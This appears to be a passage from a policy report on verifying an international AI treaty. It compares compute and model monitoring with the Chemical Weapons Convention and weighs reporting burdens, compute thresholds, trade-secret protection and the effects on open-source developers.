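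The proposals also go beyond what inspectors can do today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms best suited to a treaty still need research or are speculative, while those ready for use would help a treaty little. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known sites because inspectors could cut the power as a last resort. *An International Agreement* would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips from the start, far more access than the OPCW has at any ordinary chemical plant.

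### Where the chemical comparison fails

Al Ramiah and colleagues say their plan is partly modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The comparison is weakest once an AI model has been trained. A chemical plant has to keep running to produce more of a chemical, so a declaration made a year late may still lead inspectors to the equipment and the stock. A developer needs to train a model only once, and anyone with the weights can then copy them at almost no cost. Thousands of copies may already be elsewhere by the time a late declaration identifies where the model was made.

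Modifying an AI model also leaves fewer traces than converting a chemical plant. Converting a plant usually means moving pipes or installing vessels, changes an inspector can look for. Fine-tuning a model changes numbers in a file and leaves the chips looking the same. The evidence is mostly computer logs, which the owner can delete. Seals on the equipment would show that nobody had moved the chips, but not what they had been used for.

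AI is easier to monitor than chemical production in one respect. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, whereas makers of chemical equipment supply ordinary factories all over the world. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or about 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them, which is a good start for a register of computing power. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

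The Convention's methods therefore fit the training of large models better than anything that happens to the models afterwards. Advance notice matters more for AI than for most chemicals, and annual declarations matter less.

### The burden

The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 rule would require about 333 hours of work a year from each of 15 companies, or roughly two months of one person's time. That cost is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

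The total hours would grow with the number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a 90 per cent range of 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10²⁵ FLOP. If each model took 333 hours a year, 306 models would take about 102,000 hours a year. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would capture only 14 to 16 new models a year, but a dangerous model could fall below it as larger ones appeared. These forecasts leave out modified models, so a rule that counted them would cover more models.

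A low threshold for a short notice adds little to these hours, because the detailed questions take most of the time. Penalties could add more, because the FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which gives companies a strong reason to report anything doubtful. The government would then need staff who could tell the serious reports from the rest, and Ball and Ramakrishnan regard such expertise as one of the government's scarcest resources.

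Companies also worry about trade secrets. A competitor who saw even a short notice would learn how large the next model will be and when its training will start. The Commerce Department promised to treat everything it received as confidential, under a law that forbids publication unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The FRONTIER Act requires more public reporting but lets developers remove trade secrets. Neither approach protects a company if someone steals the government's copy, so the first notice should contain as little information as possible.

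The level of the threshold matters more to open-source developers than the form of the trigger. The department's definition of a company included universities and any other organised group, but few could afford 10²⁶ operations. Many more could exceed a threshold of 10²³ or 10²⁴. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that lowering compute limits far enough to stop small dangerous models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

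A university could probably manage a one-page notice. Heavier duties would be harder to meet once the weights were public, so an open-source developer would need the experts' finding before release. Waiting for that finding could burden a small team more than the paperwork would.
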